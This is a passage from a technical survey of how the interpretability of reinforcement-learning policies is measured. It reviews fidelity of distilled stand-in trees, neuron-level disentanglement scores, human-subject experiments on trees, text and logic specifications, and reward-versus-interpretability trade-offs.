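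At prices like those in the ConSim experiment, researchers could also afford to use language models to test all of the roughly 40,000 policies that Kohler and colleagues distilled. Each test can start in a new context, so the same model can read both policy B and the oblique tree that reproduces it without remembering the first.

Repeatability is less certain. A fixed model with fixed settings can give nearly the same answers every time, but companies replace and withdraw their models, so a score may be impossible to reproduce a few years later. Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem. Scores also depend on how the prompt is written. The ConSim replication changed how the prompt presented its information and had the reader predict one text at a time. Scores rose significantly for 8 of 10 types of prompt, although the rankings before and after the change had a correlation of 0.87.

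More basically, accuracy may be the wrong thing to record. In several experiments with people, the time they took distinguished easy from hard material better than their accuracy did. A language model's running time is a poor indicator of human effort. The amount of reasoning it writes before answering might be a better substitute, but researchers would have to test that against people's times.

Researchers can also test their evaluation methods by planting known faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, did this with language models that simulate a user giving feedback to an AI agent. They planted ten kinds of fault, such as approving broken work or pursuing the wrong goal, and tested whether existing evaluation methods gave the faulty versions lower scores. Of four sets of methods, two detected six faults, one detected five and one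 detected none.

The same approach would suit simulated readers of policies. An experimenter could deliberately include a reader that never sees the policy, one that sees a different policy and one that secretly runs the code. A sound test should detect all three. None of the four sets of methods in the study by Zhou and colleagues detected when a simulated user favoured one agent. A similar bias could arise if one language model wrote some of the policies and also served as the reader, because policies in its own style might be easier for it to interpret. Repeating the test with another developer's model as the reader would show whether the ranking changes.

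## Scores for neural policies that cannot be read directly

The MountainCar network has roughly 1,400 weights and constants, too many for anyone to follow, and most neural policies are much larger. Counting weights or operations only confirms that such a policy is unreadable. Researchers therefore score either a readable policy that imitates the network or how tasks are divided among the network's neurons.

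### Fidelity

Fidelity is the share of states in which a stand-in chooses the same action as the original policy:

- fidelity = (1/|S|) × Σ 1[stand-in(s) = original(s)]

S is a set of test states, and the bracket is 1 when the two actions match and 0 when they don't. Policies A and B agree in two of the five MountainCar states used to compare them at the start, so A's fidelity to B is 40% on that set. If all the test states were near the valley floor, it would be close to 100%.

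A stand-in can have high fidelity and still fail at the task. Suppose a network lands a spacecraft in 200 steps, and a stand-in agrees with it on the first 190. On the last ten, the network fires the main engine to slow the descent and the stand-in does nothing, so the stand-in crashes despite a fidelity of 95%. Another stand-in has a fidelity of only 90% but lands, because its 20 disagreements happen high above the ground, where it has time to correct any drift.

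One remedy is to weight each state by how much harm a mistake there could do, as Q-DAgger does in training. If the last ten states each had weight 100 and the others weight 1, the stand-in that crashes would score 190/1,190, or 16%, and the one that lands would score 98%.

Small rates of disagreement also add up. A stand-in with an independent 5% chance of differing from the network at each step has about a 1 in 29,000 chance of matching it for 200 steps in a row. After the first mismatch, the stand-in can drift into states that the test set doesn't contain.

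Fidelity also needs a baseline. If a network does nothing in 90% of states, the rule "always do nothing" has a fidelity of 90%. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, gives that rule a score of 0.

### Results from SILVER and ReShap

SILVER builds stand-ins and originally handled only tasks with two actions. Qian and Zhao (2026) extended it to Atari games in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*. They run the network for 1,000 games and use SHAP to calculate how much each input contributed to each action. They group the states by these contributions, with one group per action, and find a state on the border between each pair of groups. The network supplies the action for each border state, and they fit a tree or formula to the results. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions and therefore 36 pairs, so the stand-in learns from only 36 states.

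Fidelity poorly predicted how well these stand-ins played. A logistic regression matched 82.9% of one Ms. Pac-Man network's actions but scored badly in the game. A tree matched only 54.7% of a RoadRunner network's actions but outscored that network.

*ReShap* drops the border states and fits the stand-in to every state the network visited. It found a similar mismatch on LunarLander, for a network trained with a method called DQN:

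| Stand-in | Fidelity | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

The paper therefore treats return as the main measure and fidelity as a secondary one. This makes sense if the stand-in will replace the network. But when the goal is to understand the network, a stand-in that earns twice as much reward as the network is a warning sign, because it must be doing something important that the network doesn't.

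Some of the other matches are trivial. In both Atari games, one of the three networks took the same action in every state, so a tree with a single leaf copies it perfectly.

### Being faithful and being readable

Fidelity measures how closely a stand-in matches the network, while size and operation counts are meant to show whether a person can understand the stand-in. A copy of the network has perfect fidelity but is no easier to read. The rule "always fire the main engine" is very easy to read, but it would accurately describe very few landing policies.

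Someone who claims to have made a network understandable therefore needs good scores of both kinds for the same stand-in. *ReShap* prints its trees only to a depth of three to keep them legible, but its fidelity figures are for the full trees. A reader who wants to know how often a printed tree agrees with the network has to combine the figures on its leaves. Each leaf shows how many recorded states reach it and the share of those states in which the network took that leaf's action.

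How interpretable a tree is also depends on its inputs. The LunarLander trees test quantities such as vertical speed, but the Atari trees test 16 unnamed numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen. A reader can follow the Atari trees' tests without learning what in the game led to the action.

Kohler and colleagues evaluate their distilled programs as policies in their own right, so they largely avoid the question of fidelity. A program that performs well is useful even if it differs from the network it was distilled from.

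Neither Atari project shows whether fidelity is related to human understanding, since each tested people on only one tree.

### Rosenfeld's four measures

Rosenfeld (2021), in *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposed four measures for explanations of AI systems in general:

- **D**, the difference in performance between the opaque model and the best transparent one
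- **R**, the number of rules in the explanation
- **F**, the number of features (inputs) used to build it
- **S**, the stability of the explanation when the data change slightly

R and F become penalties that a researcher subtracts from the model's performance:

- penalty = λ × max(size − c, 0)

Here c is the largest size with no penalty, and λ is the penalty for each rule or feature beyond that. With c = 1 and λ = 0.005, an explanation with five rules loses 0.02, so a model with 95.5% accuracy would score 93.5%.

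The stability penalty is λ × (1 − similarity). One suggested measure of similarity is the Jaccard index, the number of items two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose a researcher distils the same landing network into two trees, using different recordings for each. One tree uses height, speed and angle, and the other uses height, speed and leg contact. The trees share two of the four inputs, so their similarity is 0.5. Both could have high fidelity while giving readers different ideas of what the network relies on, a difference that neither fidelity nor size measures.

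D measures the performance gap between two models and is easy to confuse with fidelity, which measures how often they choose the same action. Rosenfeld says that two models with no performance gap are equivalent, but they can still behave differently. For example, the RoadRunner tree did at least as well as its network while choosing a different action in nearly half of the states.

Rosenfeld argues that user studies can suffer from confirmation bias and that computed measures avoid it. However, Rosenfeld does not test the measures on people, and leaves the values of λ and the acceptable performance gap to future user studies. These values can determine which model ranks higher. Suppose a ten-rule tree is two percentage points more accurate than a five-rule tree. With λ = 0.005, the penalty for the extra rules is 2.5 points and the smaller tree ranks higher, but with λ = 0.003, the penalty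 is 1.5 points and the larger tree does. For policies, λ would also need rescaling for each task, because returns can be in the hundreds.

### Trees fitted to neurons

A stand-in can copy a network's actions without revealing how the network produces them. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, examine the network's neurons instead. They assume a policy is easier to interpret if it is disentangled, meaning each neuron tracks a separate aspect of the task.

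Their method suits networks with few neurons and has three steps:

1. Run the policy and record the state and each neuron's activity at every step.
2. For each neuron, fit a decision tree that predicts its activity from the state. Each path from the root to a leaf is a set of conditions, such as "the pendulum is left of upright and swinging clockwise", and stands for one behaviour.
3. Train a classifier to work backwards from a neuron's activity to a path. This lets researchers interpret the neuron when they don't have direct access to the state, for example when a car has only camera images.

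Several scores are calculated from these paths. **Variance** measures how much a neuron's activity varies while the same path applies, and lower is better. **Logic conflict** occurs when the paths inferred for different neurons contradict each other, for example if one requires a speed of at most 3 and another a speed of at least 4.

The other two main scores use mutual information, the number of bits that a neuron's activity reveals about whether a path applies. The **mutual information gap** compares the two most informative neurons for each path:

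- gap = (information from the best neuron − information from the runner-up) / entropy of the path

Entropy is the total uncertainty about whether the path applies. If it is 1 bit, and the neurons provide 0.8 and 0.1 bits, the gap is 0.7. If both provide 0.8 bits, the gap is 0, because no single neuron is responsible for that behaviour. The score averages the gap over all paths. It also reduces the second-best neuron's figure when that neuron's own best path overlaps with the one being scored, since two neurons may then look entangled only because the behaviours are related.

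**Modularity** checks whether each neuron specializes in one path:

- modularity = 1 − (sum of squared information about the other paths) / ((K − 1) × squared information about its best path)

This score is lenient when K, the number of paths, is large. With K = 11, a neuron that is equally informative about two paths and uninformative about the rest still scores 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. The published averages are all above 0.9, so they barely distinguish the networks.

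### What the neuron scores found

Wang and colleagues compared six network designs on balancing a pendulum, making a simulated robot run, and driving from camera images. The neural circuit policy, a sparsely connected design that two of the researchers had helped develop, did best overall. Its mutual information gap for driving was 0.39, while the next best design's was 0.20. In the running task, the activity of one of its neurons followed the phases of the robot's stride, and another neuron was most active when the robot was about to trip.

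The descriptions of the neurons were often wrong, though. In the pendulum task, only 24% to 47% of the conditions inferred from a neuron's activity were true of the actual state, depending on the design. In the running task, 48% to 59% were true. The trees only approximate the neurons, so they need to be faithful too.

Low conflict isn't always a good sign either. In the pendulum task, the neurons in the design with the least conflict had heavily overlapping paths, so they agreed partly because they duplicated one another.

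The researchers conclude that more disentangled policies are more interpretable to humans, but they did not test this with people. They checked their scores against three other computed measures: the number of paths per neuron, the length of each path and the number of new symbols. The table gives the range of rank correlations with these measures, with signs set so that positive values mean agreement.

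| Score | Pendulum | Running | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | −0.15 to 0.04 | 0.44 to 0.51 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Mutual information gap | 0.43 to 0.51 | 0.42 to 0.50 | 0.66 to 0.77 |
| Modularity | −0.11 to 0.16 | 0.17 to 0.18 | 0.26 to 0.31 |

The mutual information gap did best overall, but the evidence is weak. The driving figures appear to compare only six networks, and with so few, a rank correlation needs to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. All the numbers also come from the same trees, which may explain some of the agreement between them.

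The only evidence from people comes from an experiment by Lage and colleagues, in which participants read if-then rules rather than neurons. Wang and colleagues cite it as showing that size and new concepts affect readers, but it found no clear effect of either on accuracy.

### Modules and concepts in later work

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, score groups of neurons instead of single ones. They place the neurons on a plane and penalize connections during training, with larger penalties for longer ones, which encourages the network to split into modules. One of their scores is a module's isolation:

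- isolation = weights inside the module / (weights inside + weights crossing its boundary)

Another score measures whether neurons that are strongly connected also tend to be active together.

Soligo and colleagues found that separate modules emerged for movement along different axes in small grid worlds, and they confirmed this by disabling modules. In one network, disabling a module reduced up and down moves by 95%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows how the module affects the agent's behaviour. At the point where modules appeared, the average return fell by about 12% in two tasks and 0.8% in a third. The researchers say the field lacks formal metrics of interpretability, and they leave user studies to future work.

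*Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Huang and Zuo, 2025) matches each neuron to a logical formula about the state. It scores the match with the Jaccard index, which is the number of states where the neuron is active and the formula is true, divided by the number where at least one of these holds. Wider networks solved LunarLander as well as narrower ones but had lower scores.

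One LunarLander neuron scored 0.984 with the formula "both legs are touching the ground". Another scored 0.999 with a formula that combines five conditions on rotation, sideways speed, leg contact and height. The second formula matches better but is much harder to understand, so the score has the same limitation as fidelity. A high score can also be uninformative, since a formula that is always true scores 0.95 for a neuron that is active in 95% of states.

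To test an explanation of one neuron, Jiang and colleagues moved the lander from the right of the pad to the left. The neuron switched off and the agent changed engines, as they expected. But moving the lander changes the input to the whole network, so the test doesn't show that the neuron caused the agent to change engines.

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied an agent that sorts shapes into four buckets and has to discover a hidden rule. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the policy's internal activity as many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then selected features that were right at least 80% of the time about which bucket the agent chose. At least one of these features was active in every relevant decision. But when any feature in the group for a bucket was active, the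 agent had chosen that bucket only 51% of the time, because each feature makes different mistakes and these add up when the features are combined.

*Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning* (Ramavarapu, Udupi and Gautam, 2026) measures how briefly a code can describe the movement of activity between groups of neurons. Encouraging shorter descriptions improved learning on CartPole, but a pattern that is easy to compress isn't necessarily easy for a person to follow.

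None of these studies reports comparing its scores with human performance. Researchers could make part of this comparison by adapting the test that Zimmermann and colleagues used for vision networks and asking people to judge which LunarLander states activate a neuron. If a score is valid, people should do better on neurons with high scores. The result would still apply only to single neurons, whereas the lander's next action depends on all of them together.

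## How well people understood policies in experiments

Slack and colleagues tested people on classifiers. In a few other experiments, people worked with policies, and in one they judged formal rules for a robot. A valid measure of a policy's interpretability should predict the results of these experiments. But most of them compared only two or three policies, so many measures would have predicted their results equally well.

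### Trees and networks

*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* reports the smallest experiment, with fifteen people. Each person received three policies for CartPole, the pole-balancing task: a decision tree, a decision list (a tree whose tests form a chain) and a neural network. For each policy, they predicted the action in each of five states, then rated the policy on a seven-point scale, with statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow".

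People finished faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and they rated both more highly. These differences were highly significant, even with so few participants. People were fastest with the list but rated the tree highest. The paper does not report how many predictions were correct, so some of the fast answers may have been wrong.

To make the arithmetic easier for participants, the researchers replaced the trained network's weights with binary ones and left out the non-linear functions. A network without those functions can only compute weighted sums, so it is a linear map like policy B, with much easier numbers. The result is therefore closer to a comparison of trees with a simplified linear policy than with the trained network. The researchers later showed participants the full network, and participants consistently said they would have given up on it.

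Almost any measure, including a count of operations or weights, would have ranked the network last. It is harder to predict whether the tree or the list is easier to understand, but the paper only reports tests comparing them with the network.

*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also measured accuracy. Its trees end in short formulas instead of fixed actions, because the policies have to output amounts, such as how hard to accelerate. In one of the LunarLander trees, for example, if the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the angular velocity is above 0, the policy sets the main engine to 2.1 × angle + 0.2 and the side engine to 9.8 × angle − 0.5.

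In the experiment, 34 people worked out the outputs of driving policies in three forms: a tree, a paragraph describing that tree, and a network. They answered three questions about each form, and each answer had two parts, acceleration and lane change, so the highest score for each form was six. They also rated each form on a 13-item questionnaire. Each person saw only one of two driving tasks, so the results for each task come from only some of the 34 people.

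People were significantly more accurate with the tree than with the network. They were also much faster with the tree and the paragraph, and rated both more interpretable. The results were similar for both driving tasks.

Two other predictions failed. The researchers expected people to improve with practice, especially on the tree, but people were fastest and most accurate on their first question. Fatigue could explain this, or the first questions may have been easier because they came from early in a drive, when there were fewer cars. The researchers also expected a picture of the traffic to help, but people who saw one were generally slightly less accurate and gave slightly lower ratings.

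The comparison between the tree and the paragraph is more useful for testing measures, because both describe the same policy. The paragraph repeats the full list of conditions for every leaf. A balanced tree with four leaves has three tests, but its paragraph states eight conditions. With eight leaves, there are seven tests and 24 conditions. If difficulty depended on the number of conditions written out, the paragraph should be harder to understand, but the path to each leaf is the same length in both. Paleja and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy, time or ratings. This slightly favours path length as a measure, but with so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

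The comparison with the network might also distinguish between two measures, depending on which network people saw. For one task, driving on the I-94 highway, the researchers trained networks with 46, 862 and 71,426 parameters. They don't specify in their description of the experiment which one they used, but it was probably the smallest, since people had to do the calculations themselves. One of the trees for this task has four leaves, two inputs per formula and, by their count, 49 parameters.

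If people compared that tree with the smallest network, they compared two policies with nearly the same number of parameters but very different numbers of operations. The tree needs 10 operations to produce both outputs (two comparisons, four multiplications and four additions). A network with 19 inputs, two hidden units and two outputs has 46 parameters and needs about 86 operations. The results would then support counting operations rather than parameters.

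Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers use size as a measure of interpretability. They plot reward against the number of leaves, from 2 to 32, and against the number of inputs in each formula, and describe larger trees as much less interpretable. But their participants never compared trees of different sizes, and the researchers list as a limitation that the relationship between depth, the number of inputs and interpretability "is not clear".

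### One policy in four formats

The largest experiment on a policy had 231 participants, whom the researchers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Two papers report it: Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, and Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*. The policy drives a simulated car along a three-lane highway. Each person saw it in one of four formats:

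- a decision tree
- basic text that describes the tree
- modified text, with simpler language and indentation
- a program made of if-else statements

People first watched a one-minute video of the car, which ended when the car crashed or reached the finish line. They then watched four eight-second clips. After each clip, they chose the car's next actions from five options and rated their confidence. Next, they answered the same four questions with the written policy in front of them. Finally, they filled in a survey about usability and trust.

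The researchers counted the correct answers in the second round and also calculated a score for how much the policy had helped:

- score = Σ (confidence × result) with the policy − Σ (confidence × result) without it

A correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as −1, and each is multiplied by the person's confidence, which ranges from 0.2 to 1. Suppose someone answers two of the four questions correctly without the policy, with a confidence of 0.6 each time. The right and wrong answers cancel out, so the first total is 0. If they then get three right, with a confidence of 0.8 each time, the second total is 0.8 × (3 − 1) = 1.6. Subtracting the first total gives a score of 1.6.

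The score can also rise when people learn nothing. Someone who gets the same three questions right both times but whose confidence rises from 0.4 to 1 scores 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2. The number of correct answers is therefore the safer result.

These are the significant differences in how well people predicted the car's actions, excluding the count of correct answers weighted by confidence.

| Comparison | What the researchers measured | Estimated difference |
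|---|---|---|
| Tree over modified text | Correct answers out of 4 | 1.26 |
| Tree over basic text | Correct answers out of 4 | 1.14 |
| Tree over modified text | Score | 2.52 |
| Program over modified text | Score | 1.41 |

A difference of 1.26 answers out of four is about 31 percentage points. In the experiment by Slack and colleagues, trees and networks differed by 17 points on the first question. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but the format of a policy may matter as much as its class.

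The car behaved identically in all four conditions, and each format described the same tree. Any measure calculated from the policy's behaviour, such as the length of the shortest program that reproduces it, would therefore be the same for all four. So would the tree's depth, number of leaves and average path length. Explainability queries have the same answers in every format, and a solver would work from the same tree. Unfolding would turn the tree into much the same code as the program, so it doesn't help either. No one could have predicted from these measures that people would do better with the tree than with the text.

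A measure of what people actually read could have distinguished the formats. A word count might have shown that the text formats were longer, and one participant complained that the modified text had separate statements for left and right where one would do. A simulated reader could also respond to the format. But the experiment compared only four formats, so it provides little evidence for choosing among such measures.

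People's opinions did not match their performance. They rated the modified text as significantly more useful than the tree or the program, although they predicted the car's actions better with the tree. They found the program the hardest format to use, and one person called it "functionally useless". Trust did not differ significantly between formats. People who had watched the car finish had a better attitude towards it than those who had watched it crash, but they were no better at predicting its actions.

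The tree's advantage may also depend on who is reading. Among people with little computing experience, the modified text did better relative to the other formats, by an estimated 2.16 against the tree and 1.44 against the program. Neither paper explains how to combine these estimates with the overall ones. If subtracting them is correct, the tree's lead over the modified text in this group falls to about 0.36 and the program's disappears. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computing experience, so this group could include most participants.

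The two papers also give different origins for the basic text. Tambwekar and colleagues say it came from their dataset of human-written descriptions of trees. Tambwekar and Gombolay say a template generated it from the tree. If a person wrote it, it might have omitted some details or made them vague, and part of the tree's advantage would then come from its content rather than its format.

### Two studies of a Ms. Pac-Man tree

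Qian and Zhao, who extended SILVER to Atari games, tested a tree on 30 people with training in reinforcement learning. *ReShap* describes a similar test with 50 people. In both studies, participants used a single Ms. Pac-Man tree to work out the agent's action in four states. The researchers recorded participants' accuracy and response times, and asked them to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

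*ReShap*'s appendix gives the input values for each question. In the second question, three of the unnamed inputs in the Atari trees are set to 6,187.522 (feature 2), 765.015 (feature 4) and 6,892.513 (feature 12).

The questions don't fit the tree that *ReShap* says they are based on, because that tree first tests feature 13 and the questions give no value for it. They do fit the tree in the earlier study by Qian and Zhao. That tree tests whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, then whether feature 4 is at most 2,304.729, then whether feature 2 is at most 6,694.608. The values in the questions meet all three conditions, so the agent takes action 7. The 50 participants may therefore have read the older tree, in which case their answers are not evidence about the policies that *ReShap* produces.

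*ReShap* charts the answers, times and trust ratings but does not analyse them. It still concludes that the method preserves human comprehensibility and trust.

The studies could not have helped to validate a measure, whatever the scores, because every participant read the same tree. The path to the answer could differ between questions, but four questions are far too few to test path length as a measure. The studies also had no comparison group that read another kind of policy or answered without one. The researchers chose the tree partly because it had the clearest rules, and both papers list testing only one policy in one game as a limitation.

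*ReShap* contains the material for a better experiment. The trees it prints for Ms. Pac-Man and LunarLander have the same maximum depth, but only the LunarLander trees have named inputs. Researchers could have people read trees of equal size from both games to see how much the names affect understanding, which depth and leaf count don't measure.

### Judging rules for a robot

Some researchers use formal logic to specify what a robot should do instead of writing a policy for it. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can tell what such rules allow. The rules are in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for stating what must be true over time. For example, one formula requires a quantity z to stay below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. The language also has an operator that requires something to happen at least once in a given period.

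A set of these rules, called a specification, permits any plan that obeys them, so it differs from a policy, which gives an action for each state. But researchers make the same claims about specifications as about readable policies, with as little evidence. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that claimed temporal logic is interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people.

Their experiment used a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into the red team, whose players never moved. Participants saw a starting position and a specification, and chose one of three answers:

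- valid, because every plan that obeys the specification wins
- invalid, because no plan can obey it
- invalid, because some plan that obeys it loses

The 62 participants included members of the public and experts in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and check systems. After some practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. The specifications appeared as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants earned extra money for each correct answer.

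On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would get 33%. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%, more than the average participant.

Siu and colleagues then tested which factors predicted a correct answer. They measured a specification's complexity by the depth of its syntax tree and by the number of symbols it contained, counting repeats.

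| Factor | Significant predictor of a correct answer? |
|---|---|
| Familiarity with formal methods | Yes |
| Level of education | Yes |
| Whether the specification was valid | Yes |
| Format (formula, text or tree) | No |
| Depth of the syntax tree | No |
| Number of symbols | No |
| Age | No |

This is one of the few direct tests of size measures on anything close to a policy, and the measures failed it. However, the specifications tested ranged only from 2 to 4 in depth and from 17 to 49 in number of symbols. Policy B, with 37 symbols, would fall within that range, but policy A, with 6, and a program of several hundred lines would not. There was also a slight trend towards more errors on more complex specifications, and Siu and colleagues think stronger factors may have hidden a real effect.

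The analysis may have made such an effect harder to find because it included both depth and symbol count in one regression. Deeper specifications probably tend to have more symbols, and when two measures are related, each can hide the other's effect. Testing them separately, over a wider range, would give a clearer answer. The result is good evidence against using small differences in symbol count to predict whether people will judge a specification correctly, but it doesn't show that size never matters.

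The strongest pattern in the answers was a bias towards "valid". Most answers were right when the specification was valid, but most were wrong when it allowed blue to lose. People may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This mistake is dangerous for someone checking a robot, because they would miss cases where it can fail.

Counting symbols could not predict this bias, because a valid and an invalid specification can be equally long. A measure based on explainability queries might not predict it either. People did worse on the invalid specifications, even though those are in one sense easier to settle. A single losing plan proves a specification invalid, whereas proving it valid means ruling out every losing plan.

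Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to answer more questions correctly, but the correlation was only 0.28. The 13 people most familiar with the field were very confident, and no less confident in their wrong answers. Participants tended to prefer the English text, although it did not significantly improve their accuracy. Since the text spelled out every symbol in words, unfamiliar notation can't fully explain the poor results.

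Other experiments on formal logic have found better performance on easier tasks. In one that Siu and colleagues cite, students taking a course on the specification language Z were right 89% of the time when recognizing its symbols, 79% on logical implications and 63% on incomplete operations. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed data from students and researchers who had judged whether a particular sequence of events satisfied a temporal-logic formula. They did better than the capture-the-flag participants, partly because they had two options instead of three and already knew the logic. But they too had more trouble when the sequence did not satisfy the formula.

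The closest equivalent for a policy is the difference between computing one action and judging whether the policy is safe. The capture-the-flag task is much closer to judging safety, because people had to consider every permitted plan and what would happen on the board if it were followed. Symbol count might better predict how long someone takes to check a single plan, but this experiment did not test that.

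Siu and colleagues suggest asking people to choose the valid specification from several, which might reduce the bias. They also suggest showing example plans alongside the rules. Either change could improve people's judgements without altering the depth or symbol count of any specification.

### The studies and the measures they can test

In the table, a study can test a measure only if the measure gives different values to the things that people read.

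| Study | People | What varied | What it can test | What it cannot test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* | 15 | Tree, list or simplified network | Whether a measure ranks the network last | Whether a measure can rank trees of different sizes |
| Paleja and colleagues | 34 | Tree, paragraph or network | Whether a measure ranks the network last; weakly, text length against path length | Effects of depth, leaf count or inputs per formula |
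| Tambwekar and Gombolay | 231 | Format of one policy | Measures of the displayed text; simulated readers | Measures of behaviour or of the underlying tree, including depth, path length, unfolded size and time, and query difficulty |
| Qian and Zhao | 30 | Only the state in each question | None | All measures of a whole policy |
| *ReShap* | 50 | Only the state in each question | None | All measures of a whole policy |
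| Siu and colleagues | 62 | Specification and its format | Syntax depth from 2 to 4; symbol count from 17 to 49 | Larger differences in size; the work of computing one action |

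## Choosing and training policies by a measure

Researchers already use computed measures to decide which policies to keep, although few of these measures have been tested on readers. A poor measure does more damage when it is used to choose policies than when it only describes a finished one, because optimizing for the score can produce policies that score well but are still hard to understand.

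### Reward against interpretability

Kohler and colleagues used their distilled policies to test the common assumption that a readable policy has to earn less reward than a neural network. For each task, they kept the highest-scoring policy of each class, ran it for another 100 episodes, and plotted its reward against its running time and code size after unfolding.

No policy class was best in every environment. Under every measure, a neural network offered the best compromise on LunarLander and a tree did on Pong. On LunarLander, policies could become faster and smaller up to a point without losing reward. On Pong, only fairly simple policies won, perhaps because a limit on complexity stops a policy from fitting quirks in its training data. On Seaquest, which has 180 inputs, no policy reached the target score.

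These plots use running time or bytes as the measure of interpretability, so they show a trade-off between reward and computing resources. That distinction matters on LunarLander, where the winner is a network. Even the smallest network in the study needs 36 weights and constants for this task, and the largest needs 484. In the experiments that compared the two, people did worse with networks than with trees, so choosing by these plots could lead to the kind of policy that readers find hardest.

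The failure on Seaquest may be due to imitation learning rather than the small size of the policies. All the candidates learned by imitating a network, and on the Atari games the imitators earned less than their experts on average. The failure therefore doesn't show that Seaquest is too complex for a readable policy.

The training method can greatly change how much performance a policy appears to lose by being kept small. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) limited trees to 16 leaves and trained them with VIPER, which copies a network, and with their own method, DTPO, which improves the tree directly from the reward.

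| Task | Best network | VIPER tree | DTPO tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −149 | −207 | −628 |
| Navigation in a 3D grid | 53.2 | 0.0 | 49.3 |

The DTPO results alone suggest that a 16-leaf limit lowers the score on Pendulum by 479 points, but the VIPER tree shows that the loss is at most 58. On the navigation task, DTPO does better than VIPER. A trade-off curve therefore shows the best policy that a particular search found at each size, and a better search could reduce or remove the trade-off.

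Vos and Verwer also varied the number of leaves. Four leaves were enough for nearly the best reward on CartPole and 16 on Pendulum, but a harder version of CartPole, in which the pole starts hanging down, needed at least 64. They judged that even a 29-node tree for the harder version may be too large to interpret completely, but did not test this on readers.

Some trade-off between size and performance is almost inevitable. *Scheduling That Speaks* proves that deeper programs can make stronger policies, then caps the depth at four, following earlier work. Programs up to depth five include all those up to depth four, so the best of the larger set can't be worse, whether or not people find deeper programs harder to read.

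### Mazes without a trade-off

*There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* proves that a tree of small depth can always take a shortest route through a maze with rectangular obstacles. In two dimensions, the construction works like this:

1. Extend every edge of every obstacle into a line across the whole maze, and draw two more lines through the goal. The points where lines cross are called corners.
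2. Calculate the shortest distance from each corner to the goal. Some shortest route always runs from corner to corner, so these distances are enough to plan with.
3. Build a tree that finds the agent's cell by repeatedly halving the list of vertical lines, then the list of horizontal ones.
4. For each of the cell's four corners, add the distance from the agent to the corner and the distance from the corner to the goal. Head for the corner with the smallest total.

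Suppose two corners of a cell are at the same height, at x = 10 and x = 20, and are 31 and 35 steps from the goal, respectively. The left corner is at least as good when (x − 10) + 31 ≤ (20 − x) + 35, which simplifies to x ≤ 17. For diagonally opposite corners, the test uses x + y or x − y, which is about as simple as an oblique test can be.

A maze with 100 obstacles has up to 201 lines in each direction. Finding the cell takes up to 16 tests and choosing the corner takes three more, for a depth of 19. But the lines divide the maze into up to 162,409 regions (cells, pieces of line and corners), and the tree needs at least one leaf for each. Doubling the number of obstacles adds only two levels to the depth but roughly quadruples the number of regions.

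The paper measures complexity by depth, so its finding that mazes have no trade-off concerns reward and the number of tests per action. The same tree would be very large if measured by its number of leaves. Its constants are also hard to understand, because a reader can easily check whether x is at most 17 but cannot see why 17 is right without working out the routes from both corners. The tree is shallow partly because its builder has already solved the maze and stored the answer in the thresholds.

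### Pruning a tree by visit counts

A method from 2026 uses a measure to decide what to delete. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* starts from a tree distilled from a network, with up to 1,024 leaves, and assumes that rarely visited nodes are less important. The method repeats these steps:

1. Run the policy and count the visits to each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes. For a tree with 1,024 leaves, the first batch has 32.
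3. Run the smaller policy and measure its average reward.
4. If the reward has fallen too far, undo the cut, split the batch in half and try each half separately. Repeated splitting finds the nodes that the policy needs.
5. Merge neighbouring leaves that have the same action, then count the visits again.

When no candidates are left, the method retries the cuts that failed earlier, and it stops when none of them succeeds. The minimum reward for accepting a cut is:

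- minimum = min(max(previous reward − Δ, floor), original reward − Δ)

Δ is the largest drop allowed in one step, and the floor is the lowest acceptable reward. Suppose the original tree scores 236, Δ is 12 and the floor is 142. If the latest version scores 200, the next must score at least 188, which is 200 minus 12. Small losses can add up until the reward reaches the floor. This formula uses the higher of the two limits, but the pseudocode in the paper's appendix uses the lower, which would let the reward fall below the floor.

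These are some of the published stages for LunarLanderContinuous, a version of the landing task with variable thrust:

| Leaves | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 |
| 769 | 230.6 |
| 654 | 219.0 |
| 126 | 163.5 |
| 121 | 136.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 |
| 33 | 194.1 |
| 32 | 206.4 |
| 31 | 168.2 |
| 29 | 185.3 |

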